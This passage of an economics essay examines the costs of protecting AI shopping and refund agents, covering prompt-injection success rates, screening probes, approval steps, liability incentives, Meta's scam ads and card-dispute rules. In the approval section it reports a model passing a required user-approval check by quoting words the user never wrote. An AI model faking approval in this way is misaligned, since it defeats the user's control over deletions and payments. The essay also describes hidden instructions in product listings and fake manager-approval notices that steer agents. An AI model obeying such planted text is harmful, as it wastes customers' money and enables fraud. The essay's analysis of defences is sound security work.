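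To estimate losses from these rates, a deployer also needs to know how often its agent encounters an attack. Suppose the shopping agent encounters a hidden instruction in one purchase in 1,000, 2.64% of those attacks succeed, and each success wastes the whole purchase. The platform's customers then lose about 0.26 basis points of what they spend (a basis point is 0.01%, or $1 in every $10,000). Stripe's figure of one fraudulent payment in 1,000 equals about 10 basis points if fraudulent payments are of average size. For injections to cost as much, attackers would have to reach nearly 4% of all purchases. If attacks succeeded as often as the stronger Shade did, reaching 0.18% of purchases would be enough.

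Laboratory tests cannot provide the missing number. The models in Visa's shopping test often failed a task and bought something anyway, so for now ordinary mistakes may well cost more than attacks.

### Training and screening

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, used the term "robustness tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it is made more robust. One defence for image classifiers cut accuracy on ordinary pictures of faces from 99.43% to 94%.

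Defending a language model can reduce its normal performance much less, as the better defence in *PIPETTE* showed. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on a large set of realistic injections and reported no significant effect on its normal work. The protection was only partial, though. SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. A deployer that rents the model gets this training with it and pays for it only through the model's price.

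More expensive models are not always more robust. Claude Sonnet 5, from a lower tier of Anthropic's range, failed on 0.28% of attempts in the browsing test without safeguards, about a tenth of Fable 5.1's rate.

Screening what the agent reads is a separate purchase for many deployers. Anthropic's version, called probes, inspects material from tools and web pages before the model acts on it. In both coding tests, the probes stopped about 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1. They made no difference in the computer-use test, and with Sonnet 5 they stopped only about a fifth of the stronger attacker's otherwise successful attacks. The perfect browsing result also required a classifier that examines the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones.

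The computing cost depends on the size of the model that does the checking. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Suppose the shopping agent reads 100,000 tokens of product pages before it buys, and a second copy of Fable 5.2 reads the same pages and writes a 500-token verdict. The check costs 82 cents. If the check stops 78% of hijackings and each would have cost $500, it pays for itself once attackers hijack more than about one purchase in 475.

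A platform that charges a 2% commission earns $2 on a $100 order, so spending 82 cents to check the order would use 41% of its revenue. A small, specialised filter would cost far less, so 82 cents is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The agent also has to wait for the check's result before it pays.

False alarms from protective filters also reduce an agent's performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than the less restricted Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The two models have the same weights, and the difference comes from filters against cyber misuse that interrupt harmless tasks. Filters against prompt injection may reduce performance more or less than this, but a deployer that tests only how many attacks its filter stops will miss the loss.

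### Separating what the agent reads from what it does

A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that acts. One model reads the seller's page and can pass on only a price, a size and a delivery date, each in a fixed field. Another model, which never sees the page, decides what to buy. Programmers have long used a similar rule to stop hackers from hiding database commands in a form that asks for a name.

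With this design, a hidden instruction to "order four" doesn't reach the agent because no field carries it. A false price still gets through, because the agent is supposed to get the price from the page. Fake reviews also get through if the system passes on a rating.

This design prevents the agent from doing some tasks, such as paying whatever invoice has arrived. Most of the defences in the survey discussed earlier could not handle that kind of task either. The design suits the shopping agent better than an office assistant, because most purchases need only a few facts from each page.

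### Approval and spending limits

One of Google's layers of defence for Gemini is to ask the user for confirmation. A business that does the same has to pay an employee to check the agent's actions. If the employee costs $30 an hour and takes 30 seconds to check a refund, each check costs 25 cents. Checking every $40 refund is then worthwhile if the agent would otherwise wrongly pay more than one in 160 and the employee catches all the bad ones. If the employee is tired and approves everything, the business pays the same amount for checks that prevent no losses.

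Approval also has to come directly from the user, not from the agent's account of what the user said. In one case inside Anthropic, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval before it could delete something, and it passed the check by quoting words the user had never written. Anthropic found behaviour of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but that rate still matters for a payment system that processes millions of orders. A fingerprint or face scan on the user's own phone, as in ChatGPT Wallet, avoids the problem because the agent cannot produce one.

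The refund agent has a related weakness. Anthropic found its new model somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. A pasted notice that a manager has approved the refund is one such claim. The shop can look up approvals in its own records instead of letting the model judge the notice. This check probably costs little once someone has built the connection to those records.

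Spending limits need no extra computing, but they reduce sales. Suppose a platform earns a 2% commission and caps purchases at $200 unless the customer approves them by hand (these figures are also invented). Out of 1,000 orders, 100 are above the cap, with an average value of $400. Half of those customers approve the order and half give up, so the platform loses $400 in commission. If a hijacker would take $1,000 without the cap and $200 with it, the cap saves $800 per hijacking. It is worth having when attackers hijack more than one order in 2,000.

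This assumes that the platform pays for hijacked orders. If its customers pay, the cap still costs the platform $400, and the platform's only benefit is keeping their goodwill.

Some providers bar their models from certain actions entirely. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) describes leaked instructions for Fable 5.2 to refuse share trading and money transfers even when the user has authorised them. Such a rule avoids the risk by not offering the service, which makes sense for a general assistant whose maker earns nothing from transfers, but much less for a firm whose product is an agent that pays bills.

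### What agents have lost so far

In December 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that there were still no headline-grabbing cases of prompt injection causing real economic harm. That remark is now a year old, and it concerns attacks rather than mistakes.

A small experiment in 2025 shows that an agent can lose money both by being talked into bad deals and by setting prices badly. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The people who had set up the experiment bore the loss and learned a good deal from it.

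Commercial losses are less likely to become public. A shop has little reason to announce that its refund agent is easy to fool, because that would attract more attacks. When a hidden instruction makes a shopping agent buy the wrong television, the customer may return it, and the merchant will record an ordinary return. If the customer disputes the payment instead, it will look like any other dispute to the bank. Someone who pays $20 too much because a listing steered the agent may never find out.

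Large thefts are harder to hide than small ones, so the lack of headlines up to late 2025 is decent evidence against a string of multimillion-dollar hijackings, but almost no evidence about small losses spread over many customers. The lack of headlines also comes from a period when very few agents could pay for anything.

### Does a quiet record make firms careless?

Willison was discussing an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who thinks a period without successful attacks is itself a danger. Rehberger borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. An organisation skips a safety step, nothing bad happens, and after a while skipping it becomes normal. People have partly blamed this process for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to Rehberger, firms now treat the output of AI models as dependable when it is not, drop human review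 because things went well last time, and take the absence of a successful attack as proof of security.

As a rough calculation, suppose a platform completes 10,000 purchases without a hijacking, and one purchase in 1,000 exposed the agent to a hidden instruction. The agent has then faced only ten such instructions. Even if it obeys one in ten, it had a 35% chance of obeying none of them. After 10,000 good purchases, the platform's managers may well decide that the approval screen is unnecessary.

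Bruce Schneier, another security researcher, put the technical case more strongly in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted that August, saying that no AI agent was secure against these attacks and that most developers were pretending the problem did not exist. The 2026 results suggest that attacks succeed less often than his first claim implies. The coding tests show that the claim still holds if "secure" means that a determined attacker cannot get in.

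The opposite view is that agents can be easy to fool and still be perfectly useful for tasks like ordering cupcakes, because people do business over insecure systems all the time. They type card numbers into computers infected with malware. A thief needs little more than the numbers printed on a card to buy something, yet sellers tolerate the fraud, as McKenzie explained. Similarly, under the FAR.AI essay's definition, AI systems could be adequately robust even if attackers could permanently trick them into giving away 10% more in a trade, because the damage is limited.

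Card payments work despite weak security because banks block suspicious payments and reverse fraudulent ones, and because a thief who orders goods has to collect them somewhere. An agent that buys by card gets some of the same protection, since a dishonest seller has to receive the money through an account that a bank can close, and can cheat only the agents that come to its listing. Fraud checks that look for stolen cards help less.

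The refund agent has fewer such protections. It sends money to anyone who persuades it, and banks don't watch for customers who have fooled a shop's software. People who receive refunds they don't deserve rarely complain, so the shop has to look for bad refunds itself. If 2% of its refunds are bad, an audit of 200 random refunds will almost certainly include at least one, though the auditor still has to recognise it.

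## When does the ability to absorb losses lead to too little protection?

In the $16 million example, a firm that paid all of its own losses spent $3 million on protection and accepted $4 million of losses, however rich it was. A firm that can easily absorb losses may still spend too little on protecting its agents, usually because other people pay for some of the losses or because the firm does not see them.

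### Paying a quarter of the losses

Suppose the firm pays only a share s of the losses. Spending z million dollars still cuts the total loss to 16/(1 + z) million dollars, so the firm's own cost is

z + s × 16/(1 + z).

This is lowest when z = 4√s − 1, or at zero if that number is negative.

| Firm's share of losses | Spending ($m) | Residual loss ($m) | Borne by the firm ($m) | Borne by others ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
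|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 11.4 | 12.9 |
| 6.25% (one-sixteenth) | 0 | 16.0 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |

A firm that pays a quarter of the losses spends $1 million on protection instead of $3 million. The remaining losses double to $8 million, of which other people bear $6 million, and the total cost of protection and losses rises from $7 million to $9 million. The firm's choice makes sense from its own point of view, because spending another $2 million would reduce its own losses by only $1 million. Everyone else would save $3 million, so they could pay the firm to spend more and still save money, but thousands of shoppers who each lose a few dollars have no practical way to arrange this.

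The waste starts small and grows faster as a firm pays a smaller share of its losses. A firm that pays half of its losses raises the total cost by only 7%, while one that pays a tenth raises it by 84%. Reducing the firm's share from a quarter to a tenth therefore adds far more waste than reducing it from all to three quarters.

A firm that bears one-sixteenth of the losses buys no protection. The first dollar of protection prevents $16 of losses, so it saves this firm one dollar, and every later dollar saves less. More generally, a firm buys nothing when its share is below one divided by the loss that the first dollar prevents. If the first dollar spent on a basic filter prevents $100 of losses, even a firm with a 2% share will buy some filtering, which may be why firms with little at stake still have basic filters.

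The damage can be worse on other loss curves. In the second Gordon-Loeb family, each extra dollar spent on protection removes the same fraction of the remaining loss. If the first dollar prevents $10 of loss, a firm that bears the whole loss spends $3.7 million on protection and leaves a loss of $1.6 million. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss spends $1.5 million and leaves $6.4 million, so the residual loss quadruples instead of doubling.

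Bearing a low share of the losses also affects whether a firm uses an agent at all. In the main example, the firm that bears a quarter of the losses pays $3 million a year for protection and its share of the losses. If the agent earns the firm $5 million and benefits nobody else, the firm gains $2 million by using it, while everyone together loses $4 million. A firm that bore all the losses would pay at least $7 million, so it would not use the agent.

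A platform's share of losses includes the future profit it loses when customers leave, as well as refunds and legal bills. Suppose a shopping agent wastes $100 of a customer's money and the platform refunds $10. If one in ten such customers leaves, and each would have brought in $150 of future profit, the platform loses another $15 on average and acts like a firm that bears 25% of the loss. If it has no serious rivals and only one customer in a hundred leaves, its share is 11.5%, and its best spending on protection in the example falls from $1 million to about $360,000. Rich platforms often have few rivals, and they can write contracts that leave losses with merchants or customers. An outsider might blame poor protection on a platform's wealth when the cause is its customers' lack of alternatives.

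### Firms too poor to pay for the harm

A firm's share can also be low because it has too little money to pay. Economists call such firms, and people like them, judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. This person can lose only $30,000, so a liability of $100,000 is no more of a threat than one of $30,000.

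The $16 million example leads to the same result if the expected loss comes from one rare disaster. Suppose an attack on a platform's agents would cost $100 million and has a 16% chance of happening without protection, and that spending z million dollars on protection cuts the chance to 16%/(1 + z). A firm with at least $100 million spends $3 million, which cuts the chance to 4%. A firm with $25 million acts as if the attack would cost only $25 million, so it spends $1 million and leaves the chance at 8%. The expected loss is then $8 million, of which the firm bears $2 million and its victims bear $6 million, as if the firm had a 25% share. A firm with $6.25 million spends nothing.

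(Shavell treats care as an effort that does not use up the firm's assets. If the firm has to pay for protection out of the same $25 million, it spends slightly more, about $1.04 million, because it cannot lose in the disaster what it has already spent.)

Protection therefore rises with wealth until the firm can pay for all the harm it might cause, after which more wealth makes no difference. The worst-protected agents may well belong to start-ups, contrary to the worry that rich firms protect too little. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in the bank has agents that shop for 100,000 people. If a hidden instruction costs one in ten of those people $500, the loss is $5 million, and the start-up can pay at most 40% of it. A rich firm can put itself in the same position by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

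The problem mostly concerns rare, large losses. A shop that wrongly pays out $40 refunds bears the full cost of each one as it happens, until it runs out of money.

Shavell also found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took too little care. Suppose the courts regard $3 million of protection as enough. A firm with $36 million can spend that and owe nothing. Otherwise, its best choice is to spend $1.4 million and expect to pay $2.4 million in damages, for a total of $3.8 million. With these numbers, every firm with more than $25 million spends the $3 million. But a court has to know how much protection is enough, which is hard for a product as new as a shopping agent. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) examined two other remedies, both of which can keep firms with few assets out of the market.

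### A price on unchecked failures

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply similar reasoning to firms that use AI agents. They think the main limit on using agents well is people's capacity to check agents' work, since the cost of doing the work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it. A firm decides how much to check by comparing the cost of checking with the losses it would bear from unchecked failures.

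They call that second cost the "priced liability wedge", written ℓ. It depends on legal penalties, insurance requirements, disclosure rules and damage to the firm's reputation. The firm chooses a checking budget B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − v(B))L,

where C(B) is what the checking costs, L is the amount of work the agents do, τ is how closely the agents follow what people want, and v(B) is the share of the work that the firm can afford to check. The best budget rises with ℓ and L, and falls as τ improves.

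The $16 million example is a special case in which agents make $160 million of purchases, 10% of unchecked purchases go wrong, and the unchecked share is 1/(1 + B), where B is security spending in millions of dollars. A firm that pays for all losses (ℓ = 1) then spends $3 million on security, and a firm with ℓ = 1/4 spends $1 million. If the second firm's purchases grow to $640 million, it will also spend $3 million. If better models cut the failure rate from 10% to 2.5%, the first firm should cut its spending from $3 million to $1 million. A falling security budget therefore does not by itself show that a firm has become careless.

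When ℓ is close to zero, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to release large numbers of unchecked agents, keep the savings and leave the risk to everyone else. They add that one firm's checking produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use. Even a firm that pays for its own failures would then check too little, because it ignores the benefit to others.

This part of the theory is an outline and includes no measurement of ℓ for any real firm. For consumer purchases, ℓ is probably well above zero when customers notice the mistake and complain, and much lower for small overcharges.

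Catalini and colleagues also see an advantage in being rich. If the law makes firms pay for failures, they expect firms to compete by promising to cover the losses, which requires capital. A promise to cover a $100 million loss is worth little if the firm has only $25 million. On this view, a firm that can absorb losses can accept a larger share of them, which gives it more reason to invest in protection.

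### Losses that nobody connects to the agent

A firm that pays for every loss may still spend too little on protection if it does not know where the losses come from. Its accounts may record an AI agent's mistaken refunds as ordinary refunds. If an agent sells on credit to people who never intended to pay, the accounts may show only bad debt.

Suppose a retailer's agent would cause $16 million a year in losses without protection, but the retailer traces only a quarter of the agent's losses to it. The retailer will spend $1 million on protection, the same as a firm that bears 25% of its agent's losses. Unlike that firm, it bears the whole $9 million cost itself. Tracing the losses properly would save it $2 million a year, so it has a strong reason to investigate if someone suspects a problem.

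A rich firm can underinvest in protection because its losses may not force it to find out what is causing them. A retailer with $10 billion in sales can go for years without investigating unexplained losses, while a small shop would soon run short of cash and have to find the cause. Of all the reasons a rich firm might underinvest, this one depends most directly on its ability to absorb losses. It is unclear how often this happens with agents, and a regular audit of random refunds would catch much of it for little money.

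Even a deployer that can absorb large losses has too little incentive to prevent those that fall on other people and are not traced to it. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish people who cannot pay for the harm they cause from those who are not caught, two groups that earlier writers had treated as one. More wealth solves only the first problem. If victims trace only a quarter of their losses to a platform, it has the same incentives as a firm that bears 25% of the losses, even if it has $100 billion.

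Harm that appears late is also easy to ignore. Catalini and colleagues describe work that passes every test when the firm accepts it but fails much later, such as software with a hidden weakness. In their model, checking costs more the longer a result takes to show, so firms check least for the harm that takes longest to appear. For example, an AI purchasing agent might sign a five-year supply contract with a steep price rise in the final year. A manager who demands a 30% annual return on spending counts a dollar of loss five years away as 27 cents, and may have changed jobs by then.

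Harm that appears late is more of a concern with new firms than with rich ones, because a large retailer will probably still exist when it has to pay for the harm, and a start-up may not. It is also more of a concern with long contracts, software or leaked personal data than with consumer purchases, where most mistakes show up within days.

### Attackers who learn and attackers who move on

A successful attack can help fund the next one, and it shows the attacker what works. If the attacker returns to the same firm, the firm bears the further loss and so has every reason to consider it when deciding how much to spend on protection. But suppose that each dollar stolen from one platform leads to three more dollars of theft from others. The platform then bears only a quarter of the total harm and will spend too little on protection. It is unclear how large this effect is for agents, especially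 how much stolen money funds further attacks. Attackers can learn, though, as the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding tests did.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which an attacker and a defender both invest in AI. The attacker's spending makes attacks stronger, and it also makes the existing defence less effective. With Bono's symbols slightly condensed, an attack succeeds with probability

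q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + D)),

where q₀ is the success rate before either side invests, h is the strength of the attack and D is the effective strength of the defence. Start with a success rate of 20% and an attack strength of 1. A defence of 3 cuts the success rate to about 6%. If the attacker then doubles the attack's strength and halves the defence's, the success rate climbs back to 17%, although the defender has not cut its spending.

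The argument so far favours spending more. Bono then considers attackers who choose among many defenders and go for the target with the highest expected reward, which gives each firm a reason to be slightly harder to attack than the others. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking $100,000 from either of two shops, and picks one at random. Each shop expects to lose $5,000. If the first spends $3,000 to cut the chance to 9%, the attacker goes to the second, and the first shop is $2,000 better off. The second shop now expects to lose $10,000, so it spends $3,000 as well. The attacker goes back to choosing at random, and the shops have spent $6,000 to reduce their combined expected losses by $1,000.

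Firms in this position spend too much on private defence and, Bono argues, too little on sharing information. If one of ten platforms spends $20,000 collecting new attacks and warning the others, and each of the ten saves $5,000, the group gains $30,000. But the platform that pays saves only $5,000, so it will not spend the money.

The formal model shows why shared information could be valuable. A firm might have ten places where attackers can get in and a fixed capacity for examining signs of attack. If it examines each place separately, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with only one place to defend. If everything the firm learns in one place also helps it protect the others, that extra advantage disappears. Bono uses an economic argument to extend this from places within a firm to separate firms, and says that the combination of too much private defence and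 too little sharing is not a formal result.

Better defence at some firms can also protect others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms access to an AI model that finds software flaws. The firms removed flaws before attackers used them. Human researchers who would otherwise have looked for those flaws examined other code instead, so some of the benefit reached firms without access. The study also found no sign that attackers had exploited the additional flaws. However, it concerns software flaws, which a firm can repair permanently, whereas an agent that resists one wording of an attack may still be vulnerable to another.

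Whether attackers move on to another target depends on the type of agent. Someone who wants a false refund can easily pick a different shop if the first has a strict agent. Shops may therefore overspend on protecting their refund agents as they compete to be less attractive targets. A seller who hides an instruction in a product listing does not choose between platforms, since any shopping agent that visits may read it. If one platform blocks the instruction, the others are no worse off, and if it reports the listing, they all benefit. For shopping agents, sharing too little information about attacks therefore seems a bigger danger than overspending on private defence.

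### One model behind many agents

Many deployers run their agents on the same few models, so one successful attack may work against all of them at once. Suppose a payment company with $25 million promises to cover the losses of 100 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through its refund agent. If the shops' failures are unrelated, more than five in one year would be very rare, and the company can almost certainly pay. If all the shops use one model and any attack that defeats one agent defeats them all, there is a 1% chance a year of losing $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year in both cases, but the company, which can absorb ordinary losses, is judgment-proof against the $100 million loss because it can pay only a quarter of it.

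A widely used model also attracts attackers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), in which two Federal Reserve economists give their own views, compares an attacker's reward from one isolated target with that from a weakness in a shared model. If the isolated target brings in $50,000 and costs $10,000 to attack, while the shared weakness brings in $1,000 from each deployer and costs $1 million to find and use, including the expected punishment, the attacker will prefer the shared model once it has more than 1,040 deployers. Each new deployer makes the model a slightly better target but bears almost none of the extra risk it creates for the others.

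Nagaraj and Lee also model firms that can pass a compromise on to one another. Each firm chooses a level of prevention and counts only its own losses. The gap between that level and the best one for the group depends on how many other firms the firm can infect, directly or through a chain, and not on its wealth. An isolated firm chooses the best level. If six firms are all linked to one another and the strength of contagion is 0.1, their formula gives each firm about 55% of the best level.

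They warn against relying on past incidents to estimate such losses. Attackers who want money mostly choose ordinary targets, so the record consists mainly of small, unrelated thefts. An attacker who wants to cause as much harm as possible would attack the shared model, and may not have tried yet. A firm that has comfortably absorbed five years of fraud could therefore still know very little about how much it would lose in its worst year. All the numbers in their paper are illustrative, so the paper explains why deployers may underinvest but doesn't show by how much.

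Checking a model with a second copy of itself does not remove the common weakness because, as Catalini and colleagues point out, a checker with the same architecture as the agent shares its blind spots. Mixing models from different providers would help, but the deployer pays the full cost of running two systems, while other deployers get part of the benefit because the model they share becomes a less attractive target.

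### Starting with cheap purchases

Catalini and colleagues note that firms first adopted AI widely for work that a person can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Payments may follow the same path, with agents buying phone cases long before they buy cars. This would keep early losses small, but it would also give deployers little reason to build protection good enough for larger purchases.

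Suppose a firm lets its agent spend up to $50 per purchase and expects to lose $1 million a year without protection. On the same type of loss curve as before, the first dollar of protection prevents exactly one dollar of loss, so the firm should spend nothing. If it raises the limit to $800 and the expected loss rises proportionally, to $16 million, it should spend $3 million on protection. Both choices are correct, even though the firm reaches the higher limit with no experience of protecting its agent.

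If good protection takes a year to build, a firm that raises the limit at once would lose $16 million in that year instead of $1 million. A firm that pays for all of its losses will wait unless the larger purchases bring in more than $15 million, but one that pays a sixteenth will go ahead if they bring in more than about $940,000. The share of losses a firm pays therefore affects when it moves to high-stakes tasks, as well as how much it then spends on protection.

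Firms do learn from low-stakes use, and mistakes cost less when agents buy phone cases than when they buy cars. The lessons about ordinary errors probably apply well to expensive purchases, but those about attackers may not, because someone who has found a reliable way to hijack shopping agents has little reason to reveal it for a $50 gain.

### Scam advertising at Meta

A clear recent example of a rich firm tolerating losses that other people bear comes from advertising rather than AI agents. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, in coverage reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta estimated in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, and it earned about $7 billion a year from scam ads that showed clear signs of fraud.

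Meta earns money from these ads and does not bear the loss when one cheats a user. Its automated systems banned an advertiser only if they estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, Meta charged suspected scammers more. A firm that uses this threshold acts as if wrongly banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue. That ratio makes sense for a company that loses the honest advertiser's payments and does not have to compensate the scammer's victims, but it would make far less sense if Meta had to repay them.

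Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to one document, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with the highest legal risk, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The fines did not give Meta a large enough share of the losses to change its decision. In early 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million over six months. It could have afforded more, since it planned to spend up to $72 billion on capital projects that year.

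Meta did act when scams hurt its own interests. In 2022 it classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem, but told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. Meta was also able to reduce the problem. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

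Meta disputes much of this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, the China team was always temporary, and Meta had cut user reports of scam ads by 58% in 18 months. The company also planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads to 5.8% by 2027. These replies leave room for doubt about the size of the problem, but they do less to explain why Meta would weigh fines against advertising revenue when deciding how much to protect its users.

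The case is better evidence for the loss-share argument than for a general suspicion of rich firms, because a small website that earned money from scam ads and faced no fines would have the same incentive. An agent platform that takes a commission on every order has a weaker incentive of this kind, since it still earns $2 when a dishonest listing tricks its agent into a $100 purchase. But the platform's users know which agent made the purchase, while someone who loses savings to a fake investment may not blame the site that showed the ad.

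Governments are now trying to raise Meta's share. Rhode Island sued the company in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). On 3 December, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam ads broke EU law. Meta firmly rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million ads in the past year (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual global revenue. Based on 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion, the maximum fine would be over $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion Meta had expected to pay.

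## Who pays when an agent's card purchase goes wrong?

People who lose money to a scam advertisement usually have to recover it themselves, but the card networks and US law both give card users ways to get their money back. Someone else then has to pay, and the rules about who pays largely determine how much of the loss an agent platform bears.

Suppose a user asks her shopping agent for a television under $600 that suits a games console. The agent uses her credit card to buy a $500 television from an honest shop. The shop paid $450 for it, and the platform earns a 2% commission, or $10. (These amounts are invented.) The purchase could go wrong because an attacker hijacks the agent, the agent misreads her request, or she changes her mind.

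### The steps of a dispute

The cardholder complains to the bank that issued her card, which treats the complaint as a fraud claim if she says she never authorised the payment, and as a consumer dispute if she accepts that she paid but says the goods are wrong. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute services to merchants, points out that the banks' codes describe the cardholder's claim and not the agent's role. The same purchase can therefore be treated as either fraud or a consumer dispute, depending on what she tells the bank.

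The issuer credits her account and sends the dispute through the card network to the acquirer. The acquirer takes the $500 back from the shop and charges it a fee, here $25. The shop can accept this or send back evidence that the charge was valid. If the evidence persuades the issuer, it charges the cardholder again. If not, the banks can ask the card network to decide. A shop that loses the dispute and does not get the television back has lost $475 on the television and the fee. If the shop cannot pay, the acquirer bears the loss.

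The agent platform has no role in this process. OpenAI's guidance for its Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for passing orders from agents to shops, makes the seller the "merchant of record", so the seller handles refunds and chargebacks. A rival standard from Google, Shopify and others does the same. According to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, Visa's and Mastercard's public guides contain no dispute code for agent purchases.

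### A hijacked agent

Suppose the agent reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the order to a different address. The shop delivers the television to the attacker. The user is charged $500 but never receives the television, and she tells her bank that she did not authorise the payment.

The $50 cap on a cardholder's liability in Regulation Z, the US credit-card rule, applies only to unauthorised use of the card. Use is unauthorised if the person who made the payment had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to make it and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave, and implied authority covers whatever the task obviously requires, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads the seller to reasonably believe that someone is allowed to act for her, even if they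 aren't.

She gave the agent her card and a $600 limit, so a $500 order probably looked to the shop like one she wanted. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, argues that the standard is broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its actual authority. The briefing considers the law on disputes between users and their banks largely settled. A user who gives her card details to another person or an AI is responsible for the resulting charges, unless she has told the bank that she has withdrawn permission or unless the bank broke its own security procedures.

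The answer should be different if the seller planted the hidden instruction. A seller who tricked the agent cannot reasonably believe that the user wanted the purchase, so the agent would seem to lack apparent authority. A thief who breaks into the user's account with the platform and places an order has no authority either, and the $50 cap should apply. But Chargeflow notes that regulators have not yet applied these definitions to AI agents, so nobody can be sure how a bank or a court would treat any of these cases.

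Card networks go further than the law and promise cardholders that they will owe nothing for unauthorised payments. But if the bank concludes that the agent had authority, that promise does not apply and the cardholder loses the full $500. The bank may still refund her if it decides that a good customer is worth more than $500.

### When authentication moves the loss to the issuer

If the bank that issued the card accepts that the purchase was fraud, the shop bears the loss by default, as with most online sales. The bank bears it instead if the buyer passed a check called 3-D Secure, which shoppers sometimes notice as a one-time code or a request to open their banking app. In that case the shop keeps the $500. This liability shift makes some sense, since the bank confirmed the buyer's identity and the shop relied on that confirmation.

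Agents tend to fail this check. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains that the bank usually tries to recognise the buyer without asking anything, using up to 150 pieces of data about the device, its location and the buyer's behaviour. An agent's request comes from a data centre, with no typing rhythm or screen touches. The bank becomes suspicious and asks for a code, but the agent has no phone to receive it, so the payment times out. A shop that wants the agent's business may then have to take the payment without the check and carry the risk of fraud itself.

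The card networks register agents, have the user approve purchases on her own device, and issue a token in place of the card number. According to Chargeflow, the issuer typically carries the fraud risk on payments that are both authenticated and tokenised, but an agent's signature alone does not shift the loss to the issuer. A token can show that the card is real and which agent is using it, but not that the cardholder wanted the purchase, so a shop should look for the authentication record before it assumes that the issuer will pay.

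This works best when the user is there to approve the purchase. Card networks distinguish payments the cardholder starts from those the merchant starts later with the cardholder's earlier permission, such as a monthly subscription. FBT Gibbons observes that a purchase by an agent told to buy when the price drops fits neither category. The user is not present when the agent pays, and the agent may have picked a shop she has never used, so there is no earlier payment to link the new one to.

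New protocols are meant to fill this gap with signed records of what the user allowed. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses separate signed elements for the agent's identity, the consumer's identity and the payment details. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign her instructions and the contents of the basket. FBT Gibbons expects such signatures to counter prompt injections that change an order on its way to the shop. They should certainly stop an agent with a $600 limit from spending $900. Like tokens, they would not stop a listing from persuading the agent to pay $500 for a bad television.

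The liability shift moves the loss from the shop to the card issuer, and the platform pays nothing in either case. An issuer that carries the fraud risk has a reason to be strict with agents. Goodwin's lawyers note that banks can restrict or forbid the use of their cards for agent payments.

### Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow reports that the 24 October edition of Visa's rulebook requires an agent provider to check the user's identity and get her consent before it stores a card or acts on instructions. The instructions must carry an expiry date. The agent may buy only within the criteria the user has set and must pay with the token Visa provides. The order confirmation must stay available for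 at least 120 days.

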